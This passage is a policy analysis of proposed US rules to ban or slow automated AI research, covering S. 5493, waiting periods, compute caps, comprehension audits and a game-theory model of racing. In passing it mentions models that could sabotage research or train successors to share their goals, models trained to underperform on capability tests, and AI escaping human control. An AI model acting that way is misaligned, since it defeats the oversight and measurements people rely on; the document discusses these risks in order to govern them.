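The same model can do most of this work, from completing a programmer's lines to running the overnight agent. Because the first trait concerns what a model can do, the model's legal status doesn't depend on how it is used. If it is good enough to run the overnight agent, using it for code completion is illegal too, and a company would have to build its code-completion product on a weaker model. In this respect the bill bans a capability, although the capability is skill at a method.

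### Casar's narrower ban

On November 6, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on November 11, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might even win Republican support. He seems to have had a temporary measure in mind, since he described it as applying until people had better control of the situation. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill he had introduced with Sanders.

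Copying the first trait into a shorter bill would also copy its problems. A skinny bill could instead forbid an activity, which would leave a capable model legal for other uses. An illustrative version might read:

> No one may run an AI system that changes how a general-purpose AI model is trained and decides which changes to keep, unless a person reviews each change before the system builds on it.

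The same five cases come out differently under this wording:

| Case | First trait of S. 5493 | Deciding words in S. 5493 | Illustrative ban on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Probably legal with a weak tool | "greatly", "the process" | Legal, as the programmer accepts each suggestion |
| Tuning of settings | Doubtful | "automate", "the process" | Forbidden, unless settings are exempt |
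| AI-written training data | Doubtful | "research and development", "capacity" | Depends whether data is part of how a model is trained |
| Overnight experiments | Probably forbidden | "automate" | Forbidden without review during the night |
| Safety research | Probably forbidden | "artificial intelligence research", "capacity" | Forbidden without review if it changes training |

The illustrative ban handles code completion well, but it would need an exemption for tuning. If lawmakers allowed a program to search any range of settings that a person had fixed in advance, a company could make the range enormous. Thirty yes-or-no options, each switching a piece of training code on or off, give more than a billion combinations, some of which might amount to new training methods. The exemption might have to limit the number of options or cover only numerical settings.

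Training data is a harder problem. If the ban covers data, somebody has to review all of it, which for R1 would have taken one person years. If it doesn't, companies can still use one of the main ways for a model to help build its successor. Lawmakers could instead require review of a random sample and of the program that selects the data, but that would be a much weaker check.

The requirement for review would mostly slow the overnight agent. Karpathy's agent kept only about ten changes a day, few enough for an engineer to read, but it would have to wait for review after each one. A company would need a night shift or would lose most of the night's work. The requirement would still leave open what a review has to involve. If clicking "accept" is enough, one employee could supervise a hundred agents overnight.

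The illustrative ban also has no exemption for safety research. Adding one would require checking for capability gains, and both would add regulation to a bill whose main attraction is that it is short.

### The critics' case and the sponsors' answers

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true, but most laws against dangerous objects are meant to do the same, and a ban on superintelligence that waited for harm would be of little use. His point about existing models is stronger. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the first trait. As Schlangen notes, it may be debatable whether Anthropic's doubled pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. By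 the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

The sponsors may well intend this, since they gave the abilities of current models as a reason to act. But it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance to reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, or with his enthusiasm about possible medical breakthroughs. A specialized program that predicts the shapes of proteins would probably be allowed. A general model that plans biology experiments and writes the code to analyze them might also be able to run AI experiments, in which case its usefulness in medicine wouldn't exempt it. Similarly, unless the bill lets a chartered company keep a system with a listed trait, the companies that most need a charter would first have to make their models less capable.

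Vagueness is a separate legal problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, as the Colorado court did with the drug-analogue law as applied to AET. "Greatly" gives an engineer little guidance when outside experts using the same data put a company's acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Prosecutors could answer that a defendant must at least have been reckless. In *McFadden*, the bath-salts case, the Supreme Court said that having to prove the defendant's state of mind eases concerns about vagueness. But the law in that case required knowledge, which is harder to prove than recklessness and so protects defendants better. The new department could also make the term clearer by publishing figures and examples, if the final law gave it that power.

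Competition with China is the most prominent political objection. In the week of the bill's introduction, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described AI development as a race the United States was winning. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also want export controls and coordination with allies. Sanders urged Trump to raise the subject with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

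These measures don't fully answer the objection, because the American ban would start before any agreement existed. An American company would have to stop, while a Chinese competitor could continue and publish its model's weights. Americans who downloaded them might be breaking the law, but the model would still exist. The sponsors could reasonably reply that a country that has already stopped is more believable when it asks others to stop. But it would also have less to offer in return, since its restraint would no longer depend on the talks.

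Some critics want a different kind of strong regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, wrote on the day of the announcement that the proposal "clearly goes too far". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and says a temporary pause, perhaps for years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

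Casar objects to voluntary commitments, saying that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. He and Sanders also have endorsements from a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The engineer, who was not speaking for his employer, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

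### Bills that measure or advise

A bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government measure self-improvement without banning it. A poor definition would do less damage in this bill than in S. 5493. If officials counted code completion as automated research, they would get a misleading statistic, whereas the same mistake under S. 5493 could send someone to prison. Officials could also revise the definition as they learned which measures were useful. Monitoring could eventually provide the evidence needed to define a word like "greatly", such as a record of how fast companies progressed before and after their agents took over a task. It would not stop a company whose progress became alarming, so Congress would still have to act in time.

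The Stop Rogue AI Act is also bipartisan. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on how organizations can deploy AI agents safely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that the guidelines would be voluntary. They would also concern the use of finished agents, so a company could follow all of them and still automate its research.

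### Prospects from January 2027

Cappelletti wrote in September that the Sanders-Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves the bill's chances of getting hearings and perhaps a committee vote. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends.

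The new majority doesn't necessarily want a ban. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, attributes the proposal to one wing of the party and quotes Sanders saying before the election that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, responded to the September debate by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

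Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Trump is unlikely to sign a permanent ban on superintelligence or a pause that starts at once, because he describes AI development as a race. The monitoring bill has a better chance because it already has support from both parties and wouldn't require any company to stop work.

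Casar's skinny bill is somewhere in between. Republicans who worry about losing control of AI might vote for a temporary limit on automated research even if they oppose a new cabinet department or a ban on existing products. But they would want to know which activities the limit covered, and Casar has so far offered only the definitions in S. 5493.

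## 2026: Rules that slow automated AI research without banning it

Congress may find it easier to slow automated AI research than to define it precisely enough to ban it. Much of the interest in this idea comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP breaks the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP found empirical support for the first claim, but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments. The letter didn't specify what companies would have to do differently.

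### Doing research with older models

About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several rules. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. They could still train stronger models and sell them right away, but their own researchers and agents would have to work with older ones.

The public would then get a new model before the company's researchers did, which reverses the usual order. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. He said it had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. The nine-month rule would remove that advantage and so remove one reason to keep strong models secret,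 but it would also give companies a strong reason to cheat.

The AI Futures Project expects the rule to delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule also slows progress only slightly if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has made a simpler proposal, that the leading lab not use its top model for frontier research. This would burden only one company at a time. But somebody would have to decide which lab leads, and the answer may depend on the benchmark. A lab that expected to come first could withhold its best results. The leading lab's rivals could also keep using their own top models, so the race might get closer.

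In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would make a company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A government agency could make the wait much longer. The legislation would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies who have roughly the same access as an employee.

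Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, as it has for years. At the other, models build their own successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. With the waiting period, he tries to draw a line somewhere between the two.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

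### One company under four waits

Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every four months. The table shows when its researchers could start using each one to help build the next:

| Model finished | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2026 | September 29, 2026 | November 14, 2026 | December 14, 2026 | June 15, 2027 |
| January 15, 2027 | January 29, 2027 | March 16, 2027 | April 15, 2027 | October 15, 2027 |
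| May 15, 2027 | May 29, 2027 | July 14, 2027 | August 13, 2027 | February 15, 2028 |
| September 15, 2027 | September 29, 2027 | November 14, 2027 | December 14, 2027 | June 15, 2028 |

On October 1, 2027, a company under the 14-day wait could use its newest model. Under the 60-day or 90-day wait, it would be using its May model, one generation behind. Under the nine-month rule, it would be using its September 2026 model, three generations behind.

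With a 60-day wait, the best model available for research is between two and six months old, compared with zero to four months with no rule. With the nine-month rule, it is between nine and 13 months old. All the waits matter more when progress is faster. If the company finished a model every month, the 60-day wait would keep its researchers at least two generations behind, and the nine-month rule at least nine.

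### How much time a wait would buy

A nine-month rule delays progress by less than nine months, because research continues with older models. Shorter waits can also cause delays that differ from their own length. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait that started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A permanent 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research went on in the meantime.

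Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. They also point out that Amodei's September essay spoke of gaining "even an extra year or two". By their estimate, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

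Some critics think Amodei's approach is too timid. In September, Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing slowing to about 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) raised his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

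### Deciding which model is new

The nine-month rule depends on when a model finished training, which isn't always obvious. Suppose a company finishes pretraining in January but continues reinforcement learning until September. If the nine months are counted from January, its researchers could be using abilities in October that the model gained only weeks earlier.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a solution in a more detailed version of the waiting rule. A developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights, and can then use that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, which makes it hard to pass off a new version as an old one. The developer may keep training the model during the wait, because a rule that also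 stopped training would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a model that is already causing damage.

However, a fingerprint of the weights doesn't reveal a better scaffold. The Mendel Gödel Machine's results suggest that a new scaffold could make a nine-month-old model a much better researcher than it was when new. A rule could limit capability instead of age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version that lets companies use only models that are no more capable than those they had some months earlier.

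That would cover improvements in scaffolds if the test included them, but a company could train its model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems check the company's records for signs of such training.

Amodei's clause has a different gap, because it covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose a regulator defines that as a gain of five points on some index, and a company's models go from 100 to 104, 108 and 112. Each model is four points better than the last, so none has to wait. In annawang's version, regulators would compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. The model at 108 would then have to wait, and the company would gain much less by splitting one big training run into several small ones.

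Both waiting rules also need a definition of AI research, since the company could still use its new models for everything else. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do. The project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Anthropic's pledge covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so it has the usual weakness of rules based on intent.

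### Capping the computing power for research

Rules could also let companies keep using their best models for AI research but limit the computing power available for it. Under the first version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, from August, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

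Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used that share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. The drawback is that companies would avoid using their best production code in experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it if the results are good.

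The newer version caps the share of computing power that a company can use for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their example used 64% of its computing power for this research before the cap. The company would log every job on its chips, and AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

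The cap counts any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This rule is easier to apply than a test of intent, but it could cover a lot of interpretability research. The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), argues that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. The main loopholes include deliberately misclassifying capabilities research and doing it on another company's chips. For example, a developer could pay an outside firm to generate training data. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

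A cap avoids the dispute over how much of a company's progress is due to AI, but it also slows research by people, which a waiting rule mostly doesn't affect. elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting rules overall. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting rule has longer-term benefits.

Waiting rules still need some of the same monitoring. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

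### Thresholds for particular activities

IFP is more worried about slowing AI unnecessarily. Under its plan, the government would identify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand misuse. IFP says AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

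For example, a threshold might apply when agents choose and run more than half of a company's training experiments without a person approving them. The plan doesn't set any thresholds. It would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and have it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could supply some of the data.

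The first step of this plan, defining the activities, is as hard as writing a method ban. But, as with the monitoring bill, a bad definition would do less harm than it would in a ban. The plan's weakness is that its incentives might be too small to matter. If a new model can bring a company's plans forward by six months, a modest tax break won't persuade the company to use the model for something else.

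### Stopping work that nobody can explain

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a way to slow automated research that doesn't depend on how capable a model is or how much computing power a project uses. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and studies it before telling the people responsible. They must then explain, at a meeting called at short notice and without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because the industry often doesn't know.

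For each important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer. If nobody can, the company must stop developing that work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until the team can answer. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything. This would make the Beijing rule's "explicit human approval" more meaningful, since a person who clicked "accept" without reading would probably fail.

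The audits can keep up with agents because they cover only a sample of the work. If people don't understand a quarter of what their company produces, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, 17 audits have about a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Auditors would therefore also look for warning signs, such as large changes that drew few comments. In a study of open-source AI projects, by June 2026 the number of human comments per line of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of the typical rate in early 2024. For code with no sign of AI use, it had fallen to 46%, so AI may not be the only reason.

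No company has tried these audits yet. People might study an agent's work just before a meeting, so auditors would ask for records showing what those people understood when they approved it. Audits also wouldn't limit the pace of research that people understand. A company with excellent documentation could accelerate as fast as its staff could learn, and AI systems that explain their work well might help them learn much faster.

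### How companies might avoid each rule

Each proposal has different weak points:

| Proposal | Relabeling | Splitting the work | Moving it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month rule | Present a retrained model as an old one | Little gain, as every version has to age | Have a foreign partner do research with the new model |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Call a new model a minor update | Improve in steps too small to count | Same as for the nine-month rule |
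| Howard's suggestion | Call the top model an unfinished prototype | Divide the company so that no part of it leads | Let a foreign affiliate use the top model |
| Cap on research computing | Log capabilities work as safety research | No gain if auditors count all the company's chips | Rent foreign chips that no auditor checks |
| IFP's thresholds | Describe an activity as one with no threshold | Keep each project below the line | Run the activity where no threshold applies |
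| Comprehension audits | Credit a person with an agent's work | Make each part simple enough to explain while nobody understands the whole | Put the work in a unit that auditors don't visit |

The audit proposal partly addresses splitting by defining a piece of work by its purpose and effect, however many parts it has. A statute could close many of the foreign loopholes by covering an American company's subsidiaries and contractors everywhere. But it couldn't bind an independent foreign developer, which could use an American model for its own research the day it was released. The nine-month rule makes this problem worse by encouraging companies to release models early.

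### Who would accept a slowdown

All of these rules need outsiders with good access to a company's records, and work to provide that access has already begun. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry. AI companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. The White House said on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

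David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to benefit itself. The charge is more plausible for the plan's risk assessments and outside testing than for its waiting period. Anthropic can easily afford the assessments and testing, while small companies may struggle to pay for them. But the waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, since they own the models they would have to stop using. Amodei also says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points despite finding Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

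Another objection is that slowing companies down isn't the best use of political effort. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on what models can do. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Better protection against hacking, for instance, would be useful even if progress slowed on its own. IFP also wants to invest in resilience, so the two approaches are compatible. But resilience would be much less useful against an AI system that had escaped human control and could work around each new defense.

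The most common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying their models and algorithms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. If these estimates are right, the United States could delay for a few months and stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary in his view.

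### When a rival faces the same choice

Conitzer uses game theory to analyze that situation. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1. Starting also causes expected damage of *r* to both players, and if both start, the damage may or may not add up. The table shows what one player gets in four cases, where 0 is the result if nobody starts:

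| Damage | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and gain |
| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start and lose |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| *r* = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Each does what the other does |

If the damage from each player adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does, so each player gains by starting if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss if *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

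The damage might not add up if, for example, self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would go without candles if the other did. But if one lights them, the house may burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suggests that people could get into this situation by habit, after years of using candles too small to do any harm.

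The two kinds of game need different rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *r* = 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by cheating even if the other obeys, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the candle game, a player who is sure the other won't start has no reason to start either. Audits and published figures on computing power might be enough in that game, because each player mainly needs reassurance.

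The game can't easily represent a waiting period, because its players can only start or not start. One way to include it is to assume that the extra time makes self-improvement safer. If the wait cut *r* from 3/4 to 1/4, both players would win a race that they would otherwise both lose. Amodei hopes for roughly this result, but his critics doubt that a few months could reduce the risk that much.

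Nobody knows the value of *r*, and the players may disagree about it. Suppose the damage isn't additive, and one player thinks *r* is 1/4 while the other thinks it is 3/2. The first will start whatever the other does. The second, who would have preferred that nobody start, will then start too.
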